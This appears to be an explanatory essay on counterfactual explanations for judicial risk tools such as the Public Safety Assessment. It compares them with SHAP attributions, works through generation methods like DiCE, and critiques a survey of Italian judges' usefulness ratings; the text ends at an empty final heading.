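# Counterfactual explanations as decision aids for judges: ratings of usefulness and effects on decisions

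## Counterfactual explanations and the decision aids judges use

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input to a predictive model would have to differ for its output to change. Suppose a judge has to decide whether to release an arrested man before his trial. The court uses a risk assessment instrument, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or miss a court date, and it rates the man as high risk. The tool also gives a counterfactual explanation, that he would have been rated low risk without his earlier felony conviction. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, use this case to ask what a judge might do with such an explanation. She might look into the charge behind the conviction and lower her estimate of his risk if the crime was not violent.

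The inputs to such a model, such as age or number of prior convictions, are called features. A counterfactual instance is one altered version of the case, together with the model's output for it. In this example, it is the same man with no felony conviction, rated low risk. The best-known alternative to counterfactual explanations is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it pushed the output up or down. SHAP is a common method for calculating those numbers. For the arrested man, a chart of the attributions might show a tall bar for the felony conviction and a shorter one for a pending charge.

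Both the tall bar and the counterfactual suggest that the conviction matters a lot, but only the counterfactual shows whether the rating would have been different without it. This difference is easiest to see in the arithmetic of an instrument that courts use.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The judges in the study by Yacoby and colleagues all worked with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an initiative that helps courts adopt the PSA, lists its users in *Implementing the PSA*, including a California county that joined in 2026. The PSA is simple by current standards. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) trace its weights to what was probably a logistic regression, a classical statistical method, with the results rounded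 to whole numbers.

The nine inputs, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists them, are:

- age at arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time
- prior misdemeanour convictions
- prior felony convictions
- prior violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
- missed court dates before that
- any prior sentence to incarceration

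The tool produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failure to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest, with higher numbers meaning more risk. A separate yes-or-no flag marks a raised risk of arrest for a violent offence.

The points behind the scores are public, in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), so anyone can work the opening case through. Suppose the man is 30, his current offence is not violent, he already had a charge pending, and his one earlier conviction was for a violent felony that sent him to prison. He has never missed a court date. His new-arrest score then looks like this:

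| Feature | Points as he is | Points without the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Age 23 or older | 0 | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | 3 | 3 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 |
| Total points | 7 | 3 |
| New-arrest score (1 to 6) | 5 | 3 |

His failure-to-appear score also falls, from 3 to 2, and he has no violence flag either way. A single conviction can add at most four points to the new-arrest total, and losing four points lowers the converted score by at most two steps. So the change from high risk to low risk in the opening case is about as large as this instrument allows. The table also shows that one event can fill several features at once, so switching off the felony feature alone would describe an impossible case, someone with a violent conviction but no conviction of any kind.

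Each place that uses the PSA draws up its own matrix to turn the scores into a recommendation, a process described in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*. A local group, usually including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial staff, makes a grid with one score along each side and writes a release level in every box. A second table sets out what each level involves, from release with no extra conditions up to regular reporting or electronic monitoring. Many places add rules for serious charges, because a person with a clean record scores very low even when the charge is grave. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the violence flag raises a defendant's risk level by one.

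Practice differs on whether the matrix may recommend keeping someone in jail. The 2018 New Jersey matrix that Yacoby and colleagues reproduce came with an instruction to recommend "no release" on a murder charge, whatever the scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research now tells courts to leave detention out of the matrix, because eligibility for detention is a legal question. Either way, the judge can reject the recommendation.

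Two counties can enter the same nine facts and get the same scores but recommend different things, because their local matrices differ. Yacoby and colleagues therefore treat the PSA and the matrix together as the model that a counterfactual explains. Under that definition, the drop from 5 to 3 for the defendant in our example explains his recommendation only if the local group assigned different release levels to the two boxes.

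A judge also has good reason to want to know when to discount the result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, in which scores on a standard measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. On that measure, 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

### Where attributions and counterfactuals part ways

For the man in the table, an attribution does little harm when it explains his point total. The points are added together, so the number attributed to his conviction is also how much the total would fall without it. An attribution can mislead when it explains his new-arrest score. Any total from 9 to 13 points gives a score of 6, so losing points within that range would not change the score.

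A second defendant is 21 and has been arrested for a non-violent offence with another charge pending. He has a misdemeanour conviction, a conviction for a violent felony that sent him to prison, and two missed court dates in the past two years. These facts give him 12 points, including three for the pending charge, which adds more than any other feature. Without that charge he would have 9 points, but nothing the judge sees would change. He would still have a score of 6, a failure-to-appear score of 5 and no violence flag.

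Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, make the general point with a toy system. It has three yes-or-no features, and it acts whenever this score reaches 1:

$$\hat{Y} = A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

With all three features present, the score is 22. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could enter the calculation. Here the values are 6, 6 and 10, so $A_3$ gets the largest weight. Yet without $A_3$ the score is 2, and the system still acts. $A_3$ can never change the decision, because it only adds to scores that have already reached the threshold.

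Computing the weights for the decision instead of the score reduces $A_3$ to zero and gives $A_1$ and $A_2$ 0.5 each. A system that acts only when $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both present gets the same weights. Yet removing either feature changes that system's decision, while the first system's decision changes only when both are removed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that flips the decision when changed, where changing only part of the set would not. Under that definition, the first system has one explanation, $A_1$ and $A_2$ together, and the second has two, $A_1$ alone and $A_2$ alone.

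*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more broadly that, for models as flexible as an ordinary neural network, a user who has only the output of SHAP or a similar method cannot in general do better than random guessing about how the model responds when a feature changes. A positive attribution does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. Linear models are an exception, which makes the theorem less relevant in court, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk assessment instruments now in use seem to rest on classical statistics. They could identify only one, at Pennsylvania's parole board, that uses more advanced machine learning. For the PSA, the problem is mostly how points are converted to scores and scores to release levels.

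Counterfactuals can also mislead, mainly by omission. If the man in the table had the conviction but no pending charge, he would have 4 points, a new-arrest score of 3 and a failure-to-appear score of 2, the same as with the pending charge but no conviction. A judge who saw only the line about the conviction would not learn from it that removing the pending charge has the same effect on his scores.

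### From loan applicants to judges

Counterfactual explanations took their familiar form in a paper about data protection law, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). The paper gives the example of a person who fails to get a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Martens and Provost had published a similar method in 2014 for software that classifies documents. It removes words from the text until the classification changes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues credit Martens and Provost with the original idea, and Wachter and colleagues describe the 2014 work as the closest to their own.

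Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactual explanations for the person about whom the machine decides. They wanted that person to understand the decision, have grounds to contest it, and know what to change to get a better result next time. None of this required looking inside the model, so a company could explain its decisions without revealing trade secrets. They acknowledged that a counterfactual that leaves someone's race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part, since each counterfactual shows only some of the things the output depends on. They mentioned experts in a passing remark about doctors choosing a treatment, but that remark concerned counterfactuals from an accurate causal model, which their own method did not use.

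European law has since moved some way towards counterfactual explanations. In one case, an automated credit check stopped an Austrian customer from getting a €10-a-month phone contract. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This explanation, too, is for the person affected by the decision.

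A counterfactual explanation loses much of its original purpose when it is given to a judge. She is not contesting the score on her own behalf, and she cannot undo a conviction. The defendant cannot undo one either. Nearly every input to the PSA is fixed by the time of the hearing, so about the best he can do with a counterfactual is notice an error in the record. But a counterfactual can still show the judge how sensitive the model is to small changes in its input, a use that Yacoby and colleagues describe. If a single entry in the record separates a 5 from a 3, she has a reason to check that entry. If some small changes would raise the recommendation and others would lower it, she has a reason to rely on it less. She learns about the model this way, but nothing new about the defendant. Yacoby and colleagues also worried that this information might feed a judge's racial bias, but the counterfactuals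 did not change the decisions of any of the eight judges they tested.

Which counterfactuals are worth showing also depends on the reader. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that warns a man he has a high risk of heart attack, and point out that it doesn't help him to hear that a woman would not have been warned. Judges don't have the same reason to ignore features that nobody can change. The PSA adds two points to the new-arrest score of anyone aged 22 or younger. A defendant a week short of his 23rd birthday cannot act on that fact, but his judge may well want to know whether those two points decide his release level.

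### What judges use now

Most American federal judges have tried an AI tool at work, though not one of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges and received 112 responses in December 2025. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of the listed tools, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Almost half (45.5%) said their court administration had provided no AI training.

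The survey listed twelve chatbots and legal research products but no risk assessment instruments, and the PSA is used mainly in state and county courts. Judges with strong feelings for or against AI may also have been the most likely to reply. The survey is the best recent evidence of how familiar AI is in federal chambers, but it does not show how judges treat a risk score.

### Liking, understanding and deciding

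Testing whether a counterfactual explanation helps a judge involves three questions that are easily confused: whether users like the explanation, whether they understand it, and whether they make better decisions with it.

Liking is the easiest to measure. The researcher shows people an explanation and asks them to rate its usefulness, usually from 1 to 5. To measure understanding, the researcher needs questions with right and wrong answers. Yacoby and colleagues, for example, asked their judges what the model would recommend if the defendant had one fewer prior conviction. To measure the explanation's effect on decisions, the researcher has to compare people who see only the recommendation with people who also see the explanation. A comparison with people who have no tool at all would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the recommendation.

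A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on the next. A judge can like an explanation she has misread, or understand it and think it is irrelevant to the defendant. She can also change her decision for the worse. Yacoby and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations raised people's trust in wrong recommendations, and I expect a reader misled in this way would rate the explanation highly.

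In their review of the tools themselves, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly distinguish whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether it changes judges' decisions. They found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. This could mean that explanations will also have little effect, since they come with recommendations that judges often override. But explanations could help if judges override the tools because they cannot see how the tools reached their answers.

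It can also be unclear what counts as a better decision. After a pretrial release, one can at least check whether the defendant came back to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that there is no comparable measure for the right amount of damages.

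## How counterfactuals are generated for a court case

To generate a counterfactual explanation, a developer searches for the smallest change to a case that makes the model give a chosen different output. Yacoby and colleagues write the search as a formula:

$$\operatorname{argmin}_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here $x$ is the defendant's actual profile, the list of feature values that goes into the model $f$, and $x'$ is an altered profile. The model's output for the altered profile is $f(x')$. The developer chooses $y'$, the different output to look for, such as "release". The function $d$ measures the distance between the two profiles. "Argmin" means the $x'$ with the smallest distance, and the condition after "subject to" limits the search to profiles that get the output $y'$.

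The hard part is choosing the distance function $d$. There is no standard answer to whether a missed court date is a bigger difference than a year of age, so the developer has to decide, and the explanation the judge reads depends on that decision.

### Listing every single edit

An invented instrument, much smaller than the PSA, is enough to show the search at work. It has four features:

| Feature | Points |
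|---|---|
| Age under 23 | 2 |
| Pending charge | 1 |
| Missed court dates | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior conviction | 1 |

A total of 0 or 1 means release, 2 or 3 means monthly contact with a pretrial officer, and 4 or more means home detention. A 22-year-old man with one missed court date and nothing else on his record has 3 points, so the instrument recommends monthly contact. There are five ways to change one feature and leave the rest alone:

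| Single edit | New total | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Age 23 or older | 1 | Release |
| No missed court date | 2 | Monthly contact, as before |
| Two or more missed court dates | 4 | Home detention |
| A pending charge | 4 | Home detention |
| A prior conviction | 4 | Home detention |

One edit lowers the recommended level of supervision and three raise it. Removing the missed court date leaves the recommendation at monthly contact, even though that entry supplies a third of the defendant's points. A defence lawyer who got the entry struck out because the defendant had a good excuse would therefore not change the recommendation.

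Yacoby and colleagues used this procedure for the PSA. They went through every combination of its nine features and kept those that were consistent, were one edit away from the defendant's case and changed the recommendation. The judges then saw the edits sorted by whether they made the recommendation more or less restrictive. Because the PSA has so few features, this search finds every consistent single edit that changes the recommendation.

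Someone still has to define what counts as one edit. In the earlier PSA example, the man's one conviction affected three features. If each edit can change only one feature, the list can never include "without the conviction", which is probably the counterfactual his judge would think of first. For a criminal record, it makes more sense to add or remove whole events and then recalculate the features from the edited record.

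### Six criteria and their conflicts

Guidotti, in *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*, a survey of the methods, collects the properties that developers want. Six of them matter most here:

- Validity: the altered profile really does get a different output. Removing the 22-year-old's missed date fails this test.
- Sparsity: few features change.
- Proximity: the changes are small in total.
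- Plausibility: the altered profile could belong to a real person, judging by past cases.
- Diversity: if there are several counterfactual instances, they differ from one another.
- Actionability: only features that somebody could change are changed.

These definitions have been fairly stable. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still bases its definition on validity and proximity, with sparsity as a common addition.

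Sparsity and proximity can favor different counterfactuals. Suppose a 19-year-old has a pending charge, one missed court date and a prior conviction, which give him 5 points and home detention. To lower this to monthly contact, a developer can change his age to 23, which changes one feature by four years, or delete any two of the three entries on his record, which changes two features by one step each. The first option is sparser, but whether it is also closer depends on how many years of age are treated as equal to one entry on a record.

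Wachter and colleagues make such comparisons by dividing each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people in the data typically lie from the median. If the typical distance in age is eight years, the four years count as half a unit. If each deleted entry counts as one unit, the age change is much smaller than deleting two entries (0.5 against 2). In a court that sees mostly young defendants, the typical distance might be a year and a half, so the same four years would count as about 2.7 units and deleting two entries would be the smaller change. Two courts could therefore use the same points and still give the same defendant different explanations, because different people had been arrested in each place.

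Requiring actionability can leave a method with no counterfactual to show. Anyone under 23 starts with 2 points on the invented instrument, so if the developer rules out changes to age, no altered profile gets the 22-year-old released. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, note that this can happen to any method restricted to changeable features. Here, the restriction would hide from the judge the only edit in the table that leads to release.

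### Brute-force search over chosen features

Single edits are easy to list when each feature has two or three possible values, but harder when a feature is an amount of money or a percentage. Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies*, faced this problem with a model for Italian rent disputes, which recommends a percentage cut in rent for a business hit by lockdown. Training software to extract the features from real court documents would have been expensive, so the researchers postponed that step and generated 600 artificial cases from 25 features. They sent the cases to a panel of 30 judges, who returned 557 decisions. The researchers then dropped the least informative features, leaving 21.

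To produce counterfactuals they used FAT Forensics, an open-source toolbox whose name stands for fairness, accountability and transparency. Its search is a brute-force procedure, which Guidotti describes roughly as follows:

1. Choose which features may change, and how many at once.
2. Divide the range of each feature into steps.
3. Build every altered profile that these choices allow.
4. Run the model on each one and keep those with a different output.

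This works with any model, because the search uses only the model's outputs. However, the number of profiles to test grows quickly with the number of features changed at once. With 21 features and ten alternative values for each, there are 210 ways to change one feature, 21,000 ways to change two and 1.33 million ways to change three. Parton and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the three features that SHAP ranked highest for the case, one at a time. With ten values each, that would be 30 profiles.

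A large SHAP weight does not guarantee that a feature can change a decision, as the toy system with $A_3$ showed, and the shortcut may exclude a feature outside the top three that would have made a more interesting counterfactual. Large steps can also overstate how much a feature has to change. If the output changes once a tenant has lost 84% of his income, a search in steps of ten percentage points first finds the change at 90%.

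*FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019) describes two ways to set the target class for a counterfactual. The user can name the class she wants, or accept any class other than the current one. For the 22-year-old, the second option would return the edit that leads to release together with the three that lead to home detention.

### When the output is a number

For a rent cut, it makes little sense to accept every change in the output, because a trivial change to the tenant's income might move the model's recommendation from 20% to 20.3%. The developer has to set the minimum change that counts.

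One way is to name a target and a tolerance. Wachter and colleagues' method, in Guidotti's account, replaces the strict condition in the formula with a penalty:

$$\lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first part grows as the output moves away from the target $y'$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the distance between the profiles. The search raises $\lambda$ until the output is within a small tolerance of the target. A judge could then ask what would have made the cut 40%, to within two percentage points.

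Another way is to split the scale in two. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, used a model that scored the risk of reoffending from 0 to 10. They treated scores above 5 as high risk and looked for profiles on the other side of that threshold. This is simple, but a change from 6 to 5 counts as a different outcome while a change from 10 to 6 does not.

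For rent cuts, the minimum change that a counterfactual should make to the recommendation could be based on the model's error. The random forest that Parton and colleagues explained differed from the judges' percentages by almost 11 points on average. A counterfactual that moves the recommendation from 20% to 25% describes the model correctly, but the change is less than half the model's average error, so a judge should not give it much weight. In their account of the survey, Parton and colleagues do not give a minimum change for the counterfactuals they showed.

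### Several instances at once with DiCE

Single answers can mislead by omission, so Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, designed a method that searches for a whole set. They called it DiCE. The user chooses the number of instances, $k$, and the method looks for the set $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

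$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{yloss}(f(c_i), y') + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \, \text{diversity}(c_1, \dots, c_k)$$

The first term penalises instances that do not get the desired output $y'$. It drops to zero once an instance is safely past the model's threshold, because pushing it further would only make the changes larger. The second term is the average distance from the real case, and the third favours instances that differ from each other. Mothilal and colleagues set the weights to $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$ after trying a range of values.

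The original version starts from $k$ random profiles and adjusts them all together in up to 5,000 small steps, each in the direction that reduces the total. It then restores the original value of any numerical feature that has changed only slightly, as long as the output stays different.

For two instances, the diversity term works out as

$$1 - \frac{1}{(1 + \text{dist}(c_1, c_2))^2}$$

which is zero for identical instances and rises towards 1 as they move apart. This is enough to score the 22-year-old's case by hand. Let the target be home detention, and let the distance between two profiles be the share of the four features on which they differ, which is how DiCE treats categories.

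| Pair of instances | Average distance from him | Diversity | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pending charge; a prior conviction | 0.25 | 0.56 | −0.43 |
| A pending charge and a prior conviction together; two missed court dates | 0.375 | 0.67 | −0.49 |

The second pair scores better, but its first instance includes an unnecessary change, because a pending charge alone already leads to home detention. A judge who read it would reasonably think both changes were necessary. The clean-up step does not remove the extra change, because it restores only numerical features and prior conviction is a categorical feature here. The reward for diversity therefore makes the explanation worse in this example. Mothilal and colleagues report the general trade-off in their own tests, where DiCE's sets were more varied than those of simpler methods but further from the original case.

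One example uses data on defendants scored with COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument. The model predicted that an African-American woman over 45, with a felony charge and ten prior offences, would reoffend. One counterfactual changes only her race, to Caucasian, and the model then predicts that she will not reoffend. This is useful because it shows that the model's prediction for her depends on race. Another counterfactual removes her prior offences and also changes her sex to male, so the reader can't tell whether her sex mattered.

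DiCE has since grown into a library with several search methods, so studies that report using it may have used quite different procedures. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) lists random sampling, a fast search through the training data, and a genetic algorithm, and uses the genetic algorithm because it did substantially better in early trials. Ibrahim and colleagues used DiCE to generate three random instances for each defendant. In one version all six features of their model could change, and in another only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge could.

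### Profiles that could not exist

A search that changes features independently will produce people who could not exist, such as the 200-year-old in an example from Sokol and colleagues. Limits on each feature rule out that case but not impossible combinations. For example, an age limit would not stop a search from turning a 45-year-old convicted in 1999 into a 19-year-old convicted before he was born. Ibrahim and colleagues kept age between 18 and 96, the range in their data, and some of their lay participants still complained about implausible instances.

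Using census data and a model that predicted income, Mothilal and colleagues found that more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible. Most of these gave someone a higher degree without making them any older. For people who already had advanced degrees, up to half of the counterfactuals suggested a lower one. To address this, the researchers added a filter that discards counterfactuals that break rules written by the user, such as that more education takes time.

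Sokol and colleagues also suggest penalizing profiles that lie far from anything in the training data. The safest option is to take counterfactuals from real past cases. Guidotti found that such methods gave the best overall balance between the criteria, though they did not excel at any one of them. For a court, written rules seem more useful than these statistical checks, because a rare record can be real and a clerk could list most of the impossible ones in an afternoon.

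### Many valid answers

Removing every impossible profile usually still leaves more than one counterfactual. For the 22-year-old, three single edits each lead to home detention. All three are equally sparse, so the formula provides no basis for showing one before the others.

Stefanowski (2026) argues in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that the usual evaluation measures do not settle such choices. Apart from checking validity, there are no clear guidelines on which measure to use, and some measures contradict each other. Developers tend to build a method around certain criteria and then show that it beats older methods on those criteria. Very similar methods can also change quite different features in the same case. A good score on proximity or diversity is therefore weak evidence that a judge is seeing the right counterfactual.

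Stefanowski proposes running several methods, pooling the counterfactuals they produce, and discarding any that is worse than another on at least one criterion and no better on the rest. If too many remain, a further rule picks the one closest to an ideal score on all criteria. In the points example, the discarding step would remove the instance with both a pending charge and a conviction, since the pending charge alone is sparser and closer. The three single edits would remain because they tie, and with so few, the simplest solution is to show them all.

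Amgoud and Cooper examine what a counterfactual guarantees. They define nine formal properties, prove that certain combinations are impossible, and derive five types of counterfactual from the combinations that remain. Nearly all existing methods produce the least demanding type, a change that works for the case at hand but need not work for anyone else. The 22-year-old's four effective edits are all of this type. A pending charge would put him in home detention, but a judge would be wrong to treat that as a general rule, because a 30-year-old with one missed date and a pending charge has 2 points and gets monthly contact.

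Amgoud and Cooper call a stronger type a necessary reason, meaning a part of the actual profile where any change would alter the decision. The man's age is a necessary reason for his recommendation. His single missed court date is not, because the recommendation would change if he had missed a second date but not if he had missed none. Amgoud and Cooper think people would find necessary reasons easier to use, since one short statement covers every alternative. They infer this from earlier research on the appeal of short explanations and did not test it on readers. They also prove that no method can supply a necessary reason in every case, so a court aid that relied on necessary reasons would sometimes have nothing to show.

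### The model's output and the defendant's conduct

To generate a counterfactual, the search changes an entry in the defendant's data, runs the model again and records the output. "He would have been recommended for release if he were 23" therefore describes the model's output when the age entry is 23. Even when the search works perfectly, the sentence is easily misread as a claim about how a slightly older man would behave. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) points out that methods such as DiCE work on the model trained on the data. Predicting whether a change in the world would alter what happens next requires causal knowledge that an ordinary risk score does not contain.

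Under the points table, the man's total falls from 3 to 1 on his 23rd birthday. The recommendation then changes from monthly contact to release, though he is no more likely to turn up in court than he was the day before.

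## Asking judges, lawyers and students to rate counterfactuals

The quickest way to find out whether judges want counterfactual explanations is to show them some and ask. By early 2023, Parton and colleagues had done this with their model for Italian rent disputes, surveying 138 people with legal training. The judges among them gave counterfactuals 4.25 out of 5 for usefulness. That score is high, but how much we can conclude from it depends on how many judges answered and exactly what they were rating.

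### A second opinion on the rent

The survey came out of a project called A.I.A.Co. (Artificial Intelligence for contract law Against Covid-19). When lockdowns closed Italian businesses, many tenants could no longer pay their rent. Landlords called in guarantees or went to court to end the lease. Many judges cut the rent instead. Some reasoned that the lockdown had temporarily made it partly impossible for landlords to perform their side of the contract, and others that good faith obliged both sides to renegotiate. Some judges rejected these arguments. Those who cut the rent had no standard figures to guide them, so they had to choose a percentage by their own sense of fairness.

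The A.I.A.Co. model outputs a recommended percentage, which Parton and colleagues call a "second opinion". They compare the model with the Milan tables, which Italian courts use to set damages for non-financial harm. A judge can depart from those tables if she justifies it, and they want her to have the same freedom with the model. She would still have to give her own reasons for the decision, whatever explanation came with the recommendation.

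Lawyers on the team chose the features for the 600 artificial training cases and set rules to keep the cases realistic, such as limiting monthly rent to between €500 and €50,000. Each case became a short court filing. The first concerns a shoe wholesaler in Pesaro that pays €15,400 a month in rent. The lockdown cut its income by 80% for eight months, and it received no income support or tax credit. The landlord has no income apart from this rent. The wholesaler asks for a rent reduction for those eight months, and the judge who receives the filing fills in the percentage.

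The researchers used the judges' answers to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A neural network did about as well, but they preferred the forest because it was more stable and less opaque.

The forest's recommendations average about 18%, so its average error of 11 points is large. That error could still be close to the lowest possible. With 600 filings and 30 judges, each filing probably went to only one judge, so there is no way to measure how much judges disagree. If two judges typically differed by 15 points on the same tenant, even a model that always gave the average judge's answer would miss by roughly 11 points.

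### Five panels of questions

Participants signed up online and gave all their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Parton and colleagues divided the questions into five panels:

1. Participants gave their consent, their profession and their level of experience.
2. They read one artificial case with the model's recommendation. They rated the presentation of the case, the quantity and quality of the information and its plausibility, and then how far they agreed with the recommendation.
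3. They saw the three features with the largest SHAP values. They rated how far they agreed with the choice of features and with the values, how confident they now were in the recommendation, and how useful this information would be in a real case.
4. They saw three counterfactual instances, one for each of those features. They rated their confidence in the instances, and how useful it would be to "have a model available from which to request counterfactuals" like these.
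5. They gave an overall assessment of predictive models in justice and their confidence in such models, and could add comments.

Over the whole dataset, the three most influential features are the share of income the tenant has lost, the amount of support received and the monthly rent. Together they account for more than 71% of the prediction. If the survey case resembled the wholesaler's, one counterfactual might lower the loss of income from 80% to 60%, another might add a support payment, and the last might lower the rent. Each would include the percentage the model would then recommend.

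A judge could easily use the first counterfactual, about lost income, because the parties may well dispute the amount and the accounts may show a smaller loss than the tenant alleges. She would have less use for the one about rent, since the figure is in the lease and nobody disputes it. But the survey had only one usefulness question, about counterfactuals in general, so a judge who valued one of the three and ignored the other two could not say so.

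The confidence question is harder to interpret. A participant who is confident in an instance might believe that the model would give that output, that such a tenant could exist, or that the new percentage would be fair. A judge could hold any one of these beliefs without the others. She also cannot check from a questionnaire whether the model would give that output.

### The ratings

On average, participants rated the usefulness of having counterfactuals at 3.72. Judges gave the highest score, 4.25, and law students the lowest, 3.50. Judges were also the most confident in the counterfactual instances. Confidence in the model's recommendation averaged at least 3.0 in every group. It rose markedly among judges after they saw the SHAP values but hardly changed in some of the other groups.

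Parton and colleagues conclude that the survey supports their hypothesis that people find counterfactuals useful. They say it confirms only "to some extent" that explanations raise confidence in the recommendation, and that it confirms this more strongly for judges.

There is a fair case for this reading. The average for all participants is clearly above the middle of the scale. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval for 138 people runs from about 3.6 to 3.85. Judges are also the intended users, and courts are unlikely to keep using a tool that judges dislike. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, suggests that perhaps the most direct test of an explainable AI system is how easily its intended users can be persuaded to adopt it. Almost all the magistrates whom Parton and colleagues contacted were interested in trying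 the finished tool in their own offices.

The trouble is that the judges gave high ratings to everything, including the way the case was written up:

| Question | All participants | Judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation of the case | 3.62 | 4.37 | 0.75 |
| Usefulness of having counterfactuals available | 3.72 | 4.25 | 0.53 |

The judges gave the top scores on every question, but their ratings stood out more for the document than for the counterfactuals. Parton and colleagues treat the top scores as a sign of strength, though goodwill towards the project, or a habit of marking generously, would produce the same pattern.

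### How many judges answered

Parton and colleagues report that 67.7% of the participants were judges, legal scholars or lawyers, but they do not give the number of judges in the text. The judges' average rating was 4.25, so if they answered in whole numbers and there were fewer than 50 of them, their number was a multiple of four. For example, eight judges could produce this average with three 5s, four 4s and a 3. Thirty judges could not, because the nearest averages they could produce are 4.23 and 4.27.

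The number matters because a small group's average can easily be far from the average of all judges. The usual 95% interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t \, \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the group's average, $s$ the standard deviation of its ratings and $n$ its size. The multiplier $t$ is a little larger for small groups. Parton and colleagues do not report a standard deviation for the judges, so the table again assumes 0.8. It compares eight judges with 30, the size of the panel that labelled the training cases. Thirty cannot be the exact number, but it shows what a larger group would have been worth.

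| Judges | $t$ | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.36 | 0.67 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.30 | 3.95 to 4.55 |

If eight judges took part, the interval includes 3.72, the average for all participants, so the survey would be compatible with judges in general finding counterfactuals no more useful than other people with legal training do. A single judge answering 3 instead of 5 would have lowered the judges' average to 4.0. If 30 judges took part, chance would be a much less plausible explanation for their high ratings.

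Both intervals are too narrow in one respect, because they treat the judges as a random sample when they had volunteered for a survey about AI in court. Parton and colleagues do not say whether any of the judges had also labelled training cases and so were rating a model trained on their own decisions.

### One case and an imagined tool

The ratings all concern one case, a limitation that more judges would not have fixed. They show how people with legal training differ in their view of that case, but not how their views would change from one case to the next. The search might produce three sensible instances for one tenant and three odd ones for another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts*, the published version of the paper, Parton, Angelone and colleagues (2024) write that the model and the findings can readily transfer to other civil matters, such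 as maintenance after a divorce. Ratings of a single rent dispute are weak evidence for that claim, at least as it applies to the explanations.

There was also no comparison group. Everyone saw the recommendation first, then the SHAP values and then the counterfactuals, so the 3.72 cannot be compared with a rating from people who saw something else. The third panel included a question about the usefulness of the SHAP information, but Parton and colleagues do not report the average, which would at least have shown which kind of explanation the same people preferred.

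The judges' rise in confidence has the same weakness. Some of it may have come from thinking about the case for longer, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to see. A second group that answered the confidence question twice, with no explanation in between, would have shown how much of the rise was due to SHAP. Even if SHAP did make the judges more confident, that would be desirable only if the recommendation was sound. SHAP values show which features produced the percentage, even when the percentage is far too high.

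Participants rated the usefulness of a counterfactual tool that none of them had used. They saw three fixed instances and then rated the prospect of requesting more. A judge can welcome that prospect without having to spend time on it during a hearing, work out which counterfactual to ask for, or deal with an answer that makes no sense.

Finally, survey participants made no decisions. They rated their agreement with the model's percentage but did not set their own before or after the explanations, so the survey did not measure reliance. A counterfactual that moved judges towards a bad recommendation could have received the same 4.25 as one that helped them reject it. The project had already collected 557 percentages from judges, and the survey could also have measured reliance by asking participants for one percentage before the counterfactuals and one after, which would have taken them a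 minute.

### What a better questionnaire would ask

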